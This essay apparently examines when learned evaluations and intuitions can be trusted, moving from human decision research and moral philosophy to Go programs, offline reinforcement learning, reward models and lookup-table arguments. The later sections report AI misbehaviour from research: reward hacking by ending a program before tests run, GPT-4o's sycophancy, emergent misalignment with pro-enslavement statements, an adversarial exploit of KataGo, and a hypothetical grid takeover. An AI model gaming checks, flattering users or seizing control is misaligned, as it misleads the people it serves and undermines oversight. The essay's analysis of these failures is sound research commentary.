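Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu (2018), in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, argue that a person who has time to consider only a few outcomes should give priority to the extreme ones. Their example is Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver. Someone who imagined outcomes in proportion to their probabilities would survive in five out of six of them. She would have to imagine the game 51 times to be 99.99% sure of imagining her death at least once, and so of refusing to play. For a disaster with a one-in-a-million chance, she would need to imagine almost 700,000 outcomes to have even odds of considering it.

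Their solution is to choose which outcomes to imagine by a different rule:

q(o) ∝ p(o) × |u(o) − ū|

Here p is the probability of outcome o, u is how good it is, and ū is the usual result in that kind of situation. The chance of imagining an outcome, q, rises with both its probability and how far u is from ū. The agent partly corrects for this bias toward extreme outcomes by dividing each imagined outcome's weight by its distance from ū when it averages them.

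The cyclist can use this rule if she knows that crashes happen. With ū at 0, a good trip scores 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 and a crash scores 0.01 × 200 = 2. A crash will therefore make up 2/2.99, or 67%, of what she imagines. If she imagines five trips and three of them end in a crash, the corrected average is

(2 − 3) / (2/1 + 3/200) = −0.50

The true value is −1.01, so her estimate is wrong, but it leads her to take the main road. She makes that choice 79% of the time. If she imagined five trips in proportion to their real probabilities, she would think of a crash, and so choose the main road, only 5% of the time.

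Lieder and colleagues suggest that memory does this automatically by storing extreme experiences more strongly. A gambler who has lost $1 on 1,345 occasions and won $1,000 once might then recall the win about as readily as a loss. A running average is not enough for this, because the gambler needs separate outcomes to choose from, whether remembered or predicted.

To test the theory, they asked 100 people online how many American adults had experienced each of 37 events in 2015, and excluded 22 who failed attention checks. The more extreme people thought an event was, the more they overestimated it, with a rank correlation of 0.46. For example, they put the number of murders far too high and the number of people who had moved home too low. But murder is also much rarer than moving home, and anyone who is unsure and guesses towards the middle will overestimate rare events. Newspapers also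 report murders more than house moves. The correlation fits the theory but doesn't rule out these other explanations.

The theory helps to explain how people can both neglect rare outcomes and overreact to them. A cyclist who has never crashed, or heard of anyone crashing, has no crash to recall, however strongly she would have stored it. Once she has crashed, the memory may come back whenever she thinks about the shortcut. Holwerda and Newell, in *What is an extreme outcome in risky choice?*, point to a gap in such accounts. Researchers haven't agreed whether an outcome is extreme because it is the best or worst available or because it is far from the middle of the range.

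### Small samples picked by pattern

People might rely on few cases even when they have seen hundreds. Plonsky, Teodorescu and Erev proposed in 2015 that people look for past moments that followed a similar series of results, and consider only what happened next. Someone who has just had two wins and then a loss would recall the other times she had two wins and then a loss.

This soon leaves her with a small sample. If wins and losses are equally likely, a particular sequence of three will occur about 25 times in 200 turns, and a particular sequence of five only about 6 times. So few cases will usually not include a rare outcome, so she will neglect it despite her long experience. Searching for patterns is a waste of effort with a fair coin, but many things do follow patterns, such as the quality of meals at a restaurant whose good cook is away every Monday and Tuesday. There, a few matching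 cases are a better guide than the average of all cases.

The pattern-matching proposal also predicts that the effect of a rare outcome can dip and then grow again several turns later, as recent results come to resemble those that preceded it. Plonsky and his co-authors reported waves of this kind in people's choices. A running average can't produce them, because the effect of a rare outcome can only fade until the outcome happens again.

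### An experiment to separate averages from cases

Wulff and colleagues suggest asking people how often they saw each outcome. Someone who kept only a single number, updated after each draw, should find this hard to answer. Limited evidence suggests that people answer reasonably well, at least when researchers pool their answers. But people could remember the outcomes and still base their choices on the single number.

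A better test would invalidate one past outcome after people had learned from it. Suppose people try a gamble 20 times and see a different picture each time. The gamble pays 2 on 19 turns and −50 on the other, so its average is −0.6. Another option always pays 1. The experimenter then announces, without prior warning, that the turn with a certain picture was a test run and doesn't reflect what the gamble really pays. She shows the picture again but doesn't repeat the result. Half of the people see the picture from the losing turn, and the others see one from an ordinary win.

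If people remember the individual turns, the two groups should now choose differently. The gamble is worth 2 without the loss, so the first group should switch to it, while the second group should stay with the sure 1 because the gamble is worth −0.74 without one of the wins. If people kept only a running average, they can't tell whether to raise or lower it, so both groups should keep avoiding the gamble. Being upset by the picture from the bad turn couldn't explain a switch, because it would put people off the gamble.

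The same experiment could show where the lasting influence of extreme outcomes comes from. If people in the first group switched when they heard the announcement immediately, but not when they heard it a week later, they would have forgotten the turn but kept its effect on the gamble's value.

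## Whether trained judgement can be trusted with unfamiliar choices

A cyclist who has never crashed on a shortcut feels that it is safe, but she can't tell from the feeling alone how many trips it is based on. Moral judgements may have the same weakness. Most people judge at once that it would be wrong to push a man off a bridge to save five others, although hardly anyone has faced such a choice. The philosopher Peter Railton and the psychologist Joshua Greene agree that people learn many of these judgements from experience, but disagree about how far to trust them in unusual cases.

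### A lawyer's hunch

In *The affective dog and its rational tale*, Railton (2014) draws on research on emotion in the brain to suggest that moral intuitions come from a flexible learning system that keeps revising its estimates of what is good and bad. He argues against treating these intuitions as automatic responses to triggers.

Railton's best-known example is fictional. A defence lawyer in a murder trial has presented overwhelming evidence but increasingly senses that she is not reaching the jury. She drops her usual detached, meticulous style, speaks from the heart and wins, so she can't have been acting from habit. Years of dealing with people, in and out of court, have taught her to notice that something is wrong before she can explain it. The story shows what a well-trained intuition could do, but because Railton invented the outcome, it can't show how often such hunches are right.

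In *Moral Learning*, Railton (2017) adds evidence from animals. When rats rest after exploring a maze, the brain cells that represent places in it become active again, in sequences that correspond to routes. Some of these sequences trace shortcuts the rats have never taken. Railton concludes that learning from experience can prepare an animal for situations it hasn't met. But the rats already know the food at the end of these shortcuts, so the results are better evidence of flexible prediction than of an ability to grade unfamiliar outcomes.

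### Two conditions for a good intuition

Greene (2017) accepts nearly all of this in *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, but argues that even very sophisticated learning produces good intuitions only under two conditions. The learner needs representative data, meaning experience of enough cases like the ones she will later judge. She also needs a good trainer, meaning a source of feedback that matches the values she really holds.

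Learning to fish in the Caribbean may prepare someone for the Mediterranean, he writes, but perhaps not for ice fishing in Manitoba. The instructor must also know which fish are worth catching, and that depends on whether the learner wants fish that are tasty, easy to sell or plentiful enough to catch sustainably. If the instructor praises the wrong fish, practice will only make the learner better at catching them. Similarly, Samuel's checkers program would have become better at losing its pieces if Samuel had reversed the sign of one term.

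Greene's extreme case is a rat whose favourite food contains a slow poison the rat can't detect. Every meal is rewarding until the rat dies, so its evaluator learns the wrong value for the food from an accurate record of the rat's experience. A world model wouldn't save the rat unless it included the poison.

Greene also distinguishes between how flexible an intuition is while it forms and how flexible it is in use. As it forms, it may draw on years of varied experience, as the lawyer's did. But once a person is using it, learning something unusual about the case doesn't change it. She can overrule the feeling, but she can't make it go away. Greene compares this to a camera that adjusts its automatic settings according to which photos its owner keeps. However well it adjusts them over time, it takes each picture with the settings it has at that moment.

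### The footbridge

Greene largely accepts Cushman's view that most people object to pushing the man off the bridge because experience has given violent acts a negative stored value. In the puzzle, people have to suppose that this violent act is guaranteed to produce the best outcome.

Their objection came from reasonable learning. Suppose someone has seen 200 violent shoves, and all of them made things worse. She has good reason to expect the same of the next one, but she has never seen a shove that saved lives, which is the kind she is now judging. Greene writes that in such cases intuitions give "the right answers to the wrong questions".

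Someone who reads the puzzle carefully can immediately change her prediction to say that pushing will save four lives on balance. But her horror at pushing is an intuition she formed earlier, and it doesn't change with the prediction. Thinking for longer may not help, because weighing a misplaced feeling against a sound calculation may only produce a compromise between them.

Greene imagines three rats that keep pressing a lever for food they no longer want. One says it presses out of duty, and another says any rat of good character would press. The third notices that pressing does nobody any good and stops, although it still feels the urge. Greene thinks philosophers have been too much like the first two rats in rejecting *consequentialism*, the view that only consequences ultimately matter, because it implies that horrible acts can be right in imaginary cases.

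Greene gives the example of slavery, which critics say consequentialism would approve of if it produced the most happiness. He asks whether anyone would agree to be a slave for half her life in order to own a slave for the other half. If nobody would, a world where slavery made people happier overall would be so unlike ours that our feelings about real slavery would be a poor guide to it.

"Saving five is better than saving one" could also be called an intuition, and Greene grants that every moral judgement rests on some basic judgement of value. But this one is about outcomes, so it applies equally to trolleys, hospitals and famines, and depends less on any one kind of case. His conditions still apply to it, because people also learned to care about the number of deaths in ordinary emergencies, where saving more people rarely meant killing anyone.

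Railton and Greene agree more closely about another well-known story, in which an adult brother and sister secretly have sex once, using contraception, and are glad they did. Most people condemn this but struggle to say why. Railton thinks the condemnation is justified because the pair took a risk with their relationship. Greene replies that past experience of birth defects is irrelevant here because they used contraception. He adds that people may also have learned over generations how badly such relationships tend to go. If so, that part of the intuition is based on good data.

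### Would you trust someone who pushed?

Railton doubts that an old stored value explains people's reluctance to push someone off the footbridge. If it did, he argues, the reluctance should fade. A man whose cellar light has broken keeps flipping the switch out of habit, but he stops after a few weeks. Philosophers have thought about the footbridge for years and still find it much more troubling than the version where a switch diverts the trolley. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the man gets new feedback every time the light fails to come on, while people who imagine the footbridge never see the five survive.

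His polls of his own ethics classes are more interesting. He added three cases to the usual ones:

- In *Wave*, someone waves at five workers, who step off the track to safety, but a sixth person responds to the same wave by stepping in front of the trolley.
- In *Beckon*, someone beckons to a man, who steps onto the track, and his body stops the trolley before it reaches the five.
- In *Bus*, someone pushes a man into a suicide bomber who is about to board a crowded bus. The man and the bomber die, but five passengers survive.

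Railton also asked how students would feel about a friend or roommate who had acted in each case.

| Case | Should act | Would trust the friend more | The same | Less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 85% | 26% | 56% | 18% |
| Footbridge | 41% | 0% | 21% | 78% |
| Wave | 87% | 20% | 68% | 13% |
| Beckon | 42% | 0% | 21% | 79% |
| Bus | 70% | 41% | 39% | 20% |

Waving and beckoning are almost the same movement, and neither is violent, yet most students approved of one and not the other. Most also approved of the violent push in Bus. A single stored value for pushing can't explain these judgements. Railton suggests that students imagined the whole situation, including what sort of person could bring herself to act. Other research gives some support to their suspicion of such a person, as people who were more willing to push the man off the footbridge also tended to score higher for psychopathic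 traits.

These were informal votes by about 40 students at a time, who saw the results as they went along. Trusting a person is also different from approving of what she did. In the footbridge case, 41% thought they should push, but nobody would have trusted a friend more for doing it. Even if Railton's explanation is correct, the intuition may be a sound judgement about people who push, and Greene could again reply that this is a different question from whether to push. Railton doesn't claim that the distrust is a decisive reason to let five people die. By the end of one course, 56% of his students favoured pushing.

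Another of his polls suggests that some intuitions change quite easily. Only 38% of students at first said that a self-driving car should swerve into a wall, killing its rider, to avoid hitting five pedestrians. Two-thirds turned out to have imagined themselves inside the car. After they saw that result, 57% favoured swerving, and a week later 63% did. Greene's point about inflexibility therefore doesn't apply equally to every intuition. But if the students' first answers depended on whether they happened to imagine themselves in the car, those answers didn't deserve much trust either.

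### When the trainer is one's own group

Greene expects moral intuitions to work fairly well for the everyday problems of living together, such as whether to lie, steal or break a promise. People face these problems constantly, and the reactions of others are mostly useful feedback.

Disputes between groups are different because they don't meet the condition about the trainer. A woman's friends may reward her for sharing their views on abortion or climate change whether or not those views are right. She then learns what her group approves of, while someone in another group learns the opposite view and feels just as sure. When two such judgements contradict, at least one is wrong.

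Greene rewrites the lawyer's story to make this point. In the new version, the prosecutor reads the jury even better than she does and uses his skill to stir up racial prejudice against her innocent client, who goes to prison because of a highly trained intuition. Learning how to move a jury had not taught either lawyer who was guilty.

But feedback from a group can improve. Greene agrees with Railton that many Americans probably changed their minds about same-sex marriage through sympathy with relatives, friends and colleagues who had come out. He suspects the change was unusually quick because gay people are born into hostile families as well as friendly ones, so even hostile groups heard from gay people among their own members. This is less likely with race, since a white couple with strong racial prejudices won't unexpectedly have a black child.

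### What counts as unfamiliar?

A rule against relying on intuition in unfamiliar cases is useful only if people can recognise those cases. In *Neurons and normativity*, Dale (2020) argues that Greene has given them no workable way to do so. Dale examines an earlier paper in which Greene described unfamiliar problems as those "with which we have inadequate evolutionary, cultural, or personal experience".

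One of Greene's examples of an unfamiliar problem was learning to drive. But a new driver can already judge distances, follow moving objects and read signs, and she has probably been a passenger all her life. No problem is completely new, and every problem has some new detail, so a useful definition of "unfamiliar" has to say how much must be new. Dale considers drawing the line by how much activity a problem causes in the brain areas that Greene associates with conscious reasoning, but rejects this because several of those areas are also involved in emotion.

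Familiarity also varies from person to person. The daughter of climate scientists may have thought about climate change since childhood, while her friend has barely considered it. Dale concludes that there is no general standard for which moral problems are unfamiliar. He adds that people couldn't reliably measure their own familiarity, because they are poor judges of their own minds. He argues that without a standard, Greene can't say when reasoning should replace intuition.

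Greene's rule can still work even though familiarity comes in degrees. Nobody can say how many trips make a road familiar, but someone who has driven it 500 times knows it better than someone who has driven it once. Dale also treats thinking about a problem as experience of it. But the scientists' daughter, who may know a great deal about the climate, has never seen how a century of climate policy turned out, so she has little more feedback than her friend does. Dale's doubt about self-knowledge is harder to answer, because a person has to notice that a case is unfamiliar before she can treat it differently.

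### When expert intuition deserves trust

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman studied errors of judgement, while Gary Klein studied professionals who rely on intuition successfully. Although they came from rival traditions, they arrived at a test much like Greene's in their joint paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). They concluded that the quality of an intuition depends on how predictable the environment is and how much opportunity the person has had to learn its regularities.

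A nurse who looks after premature babies can learn subtle signs of infection, because such signs exist and she soon finds out whether she was right. Someone who picks shares for 30 years may learn very little, because the information she uses hardly predicts their prices. A predictable environment can still involve a lot of luck. A good poker player loses many hands, but better decisions win more often, so she can learn to make them. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, say that feedback must be immediate and accurate for people to learn from it.

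Trained judgement is hard to trust with unusual moral choices because they come up rarely, their results may take years to appear, and people may disagree about whether those results were good.

Sophisticated learning therefore doesn't always produce judgements we should trust. The same kind of learning can teach a nurse to recognise infection and give a juror a prejudice. A philosopher who offers an intuition as evidence needs some reason to think that the experience behind it applies to her example, and the stranger the example is, the harder such a reason is to find. Even when she shouldn't rely on the intuition, it can be worth investigating because, like the lawyer's hunch, it may be a response to something she hasn't yet put into words.

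### Go programs and the missing positions

Researchers can test Greene's two conditions more cleanly in machines, because they can control what a program learns from. In the board game Go, players place stones on a grid and capture the opponent's stones by surrounding them. When a program learns by playing against itself, its feedback about who won is always correct, because the rules determine the winner, so incorrect feedback can't explain any failures in its judgement.

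KataGo is a Go program that plays far better than any person and estimates its chance of winning from each position. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, which first appeared in 2022, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program purely to beat it. The attacker learned to get KataGo to form a ring around some of the attacker's stones, and then surrounded the ring. KataGo kept rating its position as very strong until it could no longer save the ring.

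A program trained to attack the Go program KataGo won more than 97% of games against it at a superhuman setting, although the attacker played ordinary Go so badly that human amateurs could beat it. One of the researchers, an amateur player, learned the attacker's method and beat leading Go programs without help from a computer.

Rings like this are rare when strong programs play each other, so KataGo had little experience of them. The result shows that a program with excellent judgement on average can still make an enormous mistake. It doesn't show that KataGo's average judgement was poor, because finding the weakness took an opponent trained to look for one.

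Adding the missing cases helped only partly. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three repairs: training on positions from the attack, training against a series of new attackers, and using a different kind of network. Some of these stopped the old attack, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with other versions of the ring. The extra examples had corrected the program's judgement of some positions, but not of rings in general.

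### Why untried actions look too good

A learner usually discovers some of its mistakes by acting on them. If the diner overrates a dish and orders it, her next score brings the estimate down. In *offline reinforcement learning*, a program can't correct itself this way because it learns only from a fixed record, such as a hospital's past treatments. Researchers use this method where trying new actions would be slow, expensive or dangerous.

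Mistakes do more harm here because the program chooses the action with the highest estimate. Suppose the diner has ten untried dishes, all worth 5, and her estimates of them contain random errors with a standard deviation of 2. Her estimates are right on average, but she will pick the dish with the highest estimate, which is the one she has overrated most. That estimate will typically be about 8.1, or about 10 if there are 100 dishes.

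Kang and colleagues found that a network's output often drifts towards an average on unfamiliar inputs. Most untried actions might therefore get mediocre values, but the program chooses the action with the highest value, which can be an untried one it has overrated.

When a choice has several steps, overrating the last one also raises the values of the steps that lead to it. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2019), Fujimoto, Meger and Precup trained two programs on the same experience, but only one chose the actions that produced it. The other did much worse because it could not test the actions it overrated.

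The usual remedy is pessimism about whatever the record leaves out. Fujimoto and his co-authors restricted their program to actions like those in the record. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) instead lowers the values of other actions during training. In one version, the program tries to keep this penalty small while also fitting the recorded rewards:

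log Σ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)

The sum runs over all actions available in situation s, and a′ is the recorded action. Suppose the recorded action has a value of 6 and there is one untried alternative. The penalty is 3.05 if the program values the alternative at 9, but only 0.13 if it values it at 4. Training therefore lowers the values of untried actions that are valued above the recorded one and mostly leaves the others unchanged.

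Pessimism would keep the diner from ever ordering dish D, even if D were the best thing on the menu. It protects her from a bad estimate but doesn't give her a better one, so it can't help her tell which untried options are good.

### Reward models and the flawed trainer

Developers often train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with a *reward model*, a network that learns from human ratings to score answers. The language model then learns to give answers that score well. If the reward model favours something people don't really want, such as flattery or unnecessary length, the language model learns from flawed scores.

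In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured what happens when a language model is optimised more and more strongly for a reward model's scores. They used one large reward model in place of human raters and treated its scores as the true ones. They then trained other reward models on its ratings and used those to improve a language model's answers. At first, both the trained reward models' scores and the true scores rose. With more optimisation, the trained reward models' scores kept rising while the true scores levelled off and then fell.

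When the system generated many answers and kept the one its trainer liked best, the true score roughly followed

R = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from those the system would otherwise have given, and α and β depend on the reward model. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the true score peaks at 1 when d is 2 and falls back to 0 when d is 4. Larger reward models and more ratings reduced the decline. Because a network set the standard, the experiment couldn't show how soon real people would become dissatisfied. But Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues had already found in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) that people came to dislike a system's summaries when it optimised too strongly for a reward model's score.

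In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users excessively. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the reward that kept flattery in check. The update had done well in standard tests and trials with users. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the company released it anyway. These testers had a lot of practice with such models, so Kahneman and Klein's conditions may have held, and the testers' intuition may have deserved more weight than the measurements.

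Reward models still make many mistakes that a system could exploit. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested them on new, harder comparisons between answers, and they scored about 20 points lower on average than on the previous version of the test.

Some developers avoid reward models where they can. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained the reasoning skills of its R1 model with automatic checks of mathematical answers and computer code. It said in January 2025 that it had not used a neural reward model for this because the system might learn to exploit it. But systems can learn to exploit automatic checks too. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that learned to pass programming tests without solving the problem, for instance by making the program quit before all the tests had run. There is also no automatic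 check for whether advice is wise or a plan is fair.

### Choices that training can't include

For a very capable AI system, the choices that matter most may be ones it never faced in training. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that developers can't teach a system by letting it try lethal actions and correcting it afterwards. They have to train it in safe conditions and rely on its training carrying over to dangerous ones. For example, a system that became able to seize control of a country's power grid would first face that choice with a real grid. Developers could simulate the choice beforehand, but the system might realise it was in a simulation.

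Developers have good reason to worry about this, but the system won't necessarily misjudge the new choice, because a new plan usually has familiar parts. Seizing a power grid would involve lying, breaking into computers and endangering people, and training can cover small versions of all three. If Byrnes is right that an evaluator grades a new thought roughly by adding up its parts, such a plan could get a very low grade the first time the system considered it.

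Language models also learn from a very wide range of human writing before anyone rates their answers. This writing includes moral arguments and stories about situations that have never occurred, so later training may only have to strengthen values that the network can already represent. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues found that their models could often follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about code, although the later training included few such examples. Their reward models agreed 72.4% of the time with the raters whose judgements they had learned from, and 69.6% of the time with new raters.

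The new raters were doing the same job as the old ones, though, and other experiments have been less encouraging. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) trained strong models on a weaker model's answers to imitate people supervising a system more capable than themselves. On standard language tasks, the strong models often did much better than the weaker model. When they had to learn which answers people prefer, they typically closed only about 10% of the gap between the weaker model's performance and what they could have achieved with correct training data. This result matters most here because learning which answers people prefer is the job of a reward model.

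Harmful values can also generalise widely. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time to selected questions unrelated to code, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. Broad generalisation is therefore reassuring only if developers know which values the system has learned.

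An evaluator must be even more reliable when a system uses it to search for the best plan. Suppose it grades 999 out of 1,000 drastic plans correctly but grades the last one, a bad plan, far too high, putting it above all the others. Someone who picked a plan at random would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing the bad one, but a system that searched the whole list for the highest grade would choose it every time.

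### Noticing that one is out of one's depth

An evaluator that is sometimes wrong could still be useful if it flagged its unreliable grades. The agent could then ask for help or leave things as they were.

People can do this to some extent. Hutton (2025), in *Unreliable emotions and ethical knowledge*, argues that someone with unreliable emotions can still form reliable moral beliefs if she learns to notice warning signs, such as her own unease about her anger or other people's surprise at it. This partly answers Dale, because someone who can recognise a warning doesn't need a definition of unfamiliarity. But people who shared her prejudice would give her little warning. Her confidence isn't a reliable guide either because, as Kahneman and Klein point out, people without real expertise often don't know they lack it.

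Designers can make a machine warn of unfamiliar inputs by training a network on ordinary ones and flagging any input to which the network assigns a low probability. This can fail badly. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained networks on small photographs of animals and vehicles. The networks then assigned higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers, which were not in their training data, than to the kind of photograph they were trained on.

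Another method is to train several evaluators from different starting points and treat disagreement as a warning. If five reward models score an answer 8, 8, 7, 8 and 8, the system has more reason to rely on the average than if they score it 10, 9, 2, 8 and 3. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues found that combining reward models reduced the exploitation of their errors but didn't eliminate it, because sometimes all of them made the same mistake. Disagreement can reveal that the data left a question open, but it can't reveal a flaw in the ratings that taught every model the same wrong answer.

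Language models also have an internal signal that resembles a sense of familiarity. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces one in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When someone asks the model about a person, part of the network favours declining to answer by default, and a familiar name suppresses that response. If the model recognises the name but doesn't know the fact in question, the signal can mislead it into making up an answer. KataGo made a similar error when a board full of ordinary-looking stones led it to a confident estimate.

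Training can make a model more or less likely to answer "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right therefore scores 0.2 on average by guessing and 0 by declining. If tests deducted 1 point for a wrong answer, guessing would score 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, and the model would score higher by declining.

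When OpenAI published that paper, it gave the example of a test of factual questions on which its o4-mini model declined to answer 1% of the time and was wrong 75% of the time. A newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined 52% of the time and was wrong 26% of the time, but still gave almost as many correct answers (22%, against 24% for o4-mini).

That is real progress, but it relies on factual questions having answers that developers can look up, which lets them reward a model for declining the questions it would have got wrong. Developers can't check the value of an outcome that has never happened. They can still let the system stop and ask a person, which works well if the person knows more about the case than the system does. When a choice is unprecedented, the person may have no more experience of it than the system.

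## Whether an evaluator trained on experience understands what it evaluates

A person who has never experienced an outcome may still understand why it would be good or bad, which would make her opinion worth having. A trained evaluator might understand this too, or it might only produce the right numbers, and accurate grades alone can't show which. The philosopher Ned Block made this point in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) by describing a machine that behaves intelligently without having any intelligence.

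### A machine that holds every conversation

Block argued against the idea that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. People often read this idea into Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine. The machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which.

Block imagines a machine whose programmers have listed every hour-long typed conversation in which one side always makes sense. When a judge types a sentence, the machine picks at random one of the listed conversations that begin with it and types that conversation's second sentence. After the judge replies, the machine picks from the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth, and so on. Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", even though it responds sensibly to anything, because it only matches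 strings of letters.

Simpler programs had already fooled people. Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation of a psychiatrist picked out words such as "father" and replied with stock questions, but it seldom fooled anyone who was trying to catch it out. A defender of the test could therefore blame gullible judges for the program's success, but not for that of Block's machine, because no question that fits into the hour will expose it.

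Block compares the machine to Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once, with black on one board and white on the other. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board, so any brilliance in his play is theirs. In the same way, if the machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. But Block accepts that a machine built by people would have its own intelligence if it had its own means of learning and solving problems, just as people have their own even though their parents helped to produce it.

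An evaluator could work like Block's machine. Suppose someone lists every possible dish with the score a diner would give it. An agent with that list would always order well for her, and no one could tell from its grades that it didn't understand why she liked any of the dishes.

### How big the table would be

Eliezer Yudkowsky works out the size of a small conversation table in *GAZP vs. GLUT* (2008), where GLUT stands for "giant lookup table". He allows only the 850 words of Basic English, with ten words in each remark and twenty remarks in each conversation. There are 850¹⁰, or about 2 × 10²⁹, possible remarks, so the number of possible conversations is

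(850¹⁰)²⁰ = 850²⁰⁰ ≈ 7.6 × 10⁵⁸⁵

The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. For an hour of ordinary English, Block considers an estimate of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations.

A better layout would make the table smaller, because the machine needs only one reply to each thing the judge might say. The table would then branch only at the judge's ten remarks, but it would still have 850¹⁰⁰, or about 9 × 10²⁹², entries.

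Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a conversation such a table could support if physics set the only limits. He assumed 200 words a minute and 5 bits of information per word, or 16.7 bits a second. Each extra second therefore multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 100,000 (2¹⁶·⁷).

A store the size of the universe, with one bit in every cube 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres across, could sustain a conversation for only 37 seconds. Making the universe ten times as wide would add less than a second. Signals also take time to cross the store, which reduces the limit to about 27 seconds. With a more realistic trillion bits per cubic centimetre, a store with a radius of one mile would last 5.6 seconds.

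Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible. If "intelligent" simply meant "able to respond sensibly", an unintelligent machine that responded sensibly would be a contradiction in terms, however large the universe was. This is a good reply to anyone who defines intelligence that way. But sensible conversation can still be excellent evidence of intelligence in the real world, where nothing can talk for an hour by looking up complete replies. Similarly, accurate grades can be evidence that an evaluator understands what it grades, even though understanding is more than getting the grades right.

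### Who did the understanding?

Yudkowsky asks how a table could come to contain sensible replies. Almost every table filled at random would contain nonsense, so something must have selected the right entries. If someone computed them by simulating a human brain, the replies come from that brain, and the table passes them on as a phone passes on a caller's voice. If someone generated tables at random and picked one that sounded human, the replies come from whatever did the picking.

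*GAZP vs. GLUT* is about consciousness, but its argument applies to understanding too. Yudkowsky doesn't think the lookup table is conscious, even if it got the right entries by chance. He and Block therefore agree that the right inputs and outputs aren't enough.

McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, is less willing to dismiss the table. Programmers sometimes speed up a program by working out its answers in advance and storing them in a table. A program that multiplies whole numbers up to 100, for example, could look up 10,000 stored products. In principle, a program that modelled a human mind could be automatically rewritten as a table of conversations, without anyone thinking up the replies. McDermott argues that if the original program had thoughts, people should accept that the rewritten one has them too.

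However, a multiplication table doesn't multiply anything. If understanding is part of working out an answer, rewriting a program as a table could preserve every reply but lose the understanding. McDermott's argument makes it harder to dismiss the idea that the table understands, but it doesn't show that the idea is true.

Most trained evaluators have no hidden author who could be credited with their judgments. The diner's stored value of 5.81 for dish B came from five scores and a rule for updating a number. The scores depended on how the food tasted to her, but neither tasting it nor applying the rule involved working out what made B good. A reward model for a chatbot is more like Block's machine, since the people who rated its training examples may have had reasons for their ratings. But the model was given only the ratings, not the reasons, so it had to learn for itself what the good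 answers had in common.

### Why gaps make a difference

Unlike Block's machine, a trained evaluator also has gaps in its experience. If dishes vary in ten features, each with ten levels, there are 10 billion possible dishes. The diner would need about 27 million years to try them all at one a day. She can grade an untried dish correctly only by luck or by using something it shares with food she knows.

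*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that even his machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence. That is debatable for a complete table but clearly true of a table with gaps, which cannot usefully answer a question about a missing entry. Researchers can therefore learn a lot about a trained evaluator from how it grades new cases, but to interpret the results they also need to know what understanding would involve.

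### Knowing the reason and understanding it

Suppose a family's house burns down, and the fire chief tells their young son that faulty wiring caused the fire. The boy seems to know why the house burned down, because someone reliable has told him. But he has no idea how wiring can start a fire, so he doesn't seem to understand why it burned down. Grimm, in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, takes this example from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard.

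Grimm defends the traditional view that understanding why something happened means knowing its cause, but he says there are two ways to know a cause, just as there are two ways to know a sum. Someone who trusts a calculator knows that 207 + 86 = 293. If a teacher told her that this is a necessary truth, she could believe that too without seeing why the answer has to be 293. To see why, she must grasp how the numbers are related, which is different from accepting another statement about them.

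Grimm takes a similar view of understanding a cause. A person who understands how wiring starts fires can tell which changes would have prevented a particular fire and which would have made no difference. *Understanding as an Epistemic Goal*, also by Grimm, describes understanding as grasping what a difference depends on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) reports Robert Nozick's similar idea that understanding something means placing it in a network of possibilities. The encyclopedia also distinguishes understanding from the feeling of understanding, which conspiracy theories can give people.

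Alison Hills applies the same distinction to value. Suppose eating meat is wrong because animals suffer on modern farms, and someone learns both facts from an authority she is right to trust. If a friend asks her about eating fish, or animals kept in better conditions, she may have no idea what to say. Dishaw (2024), in *The Object of Moral Understanding*, notes that most recent work treats moral understanding as a kind of understanding why.

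Hills lists several abilities that come with understanding why something is so. A person who understands can follow someone else's explanation and give one in her own words. She can also draw the conclusion when given the reason, and supply the reason when given the conclusion, both in the original case and in a new one similar to it.

If a friend tells the diner that dish D is bad because its honey burns, she can avoid D and repeat the reason to others. If she also understands the reason, she can work out for herself that it no longer applies once the kitchen starts adding the honey after turning off the flame. She will also be wary of onions fried in sugar over a high flame, without needing another warning.

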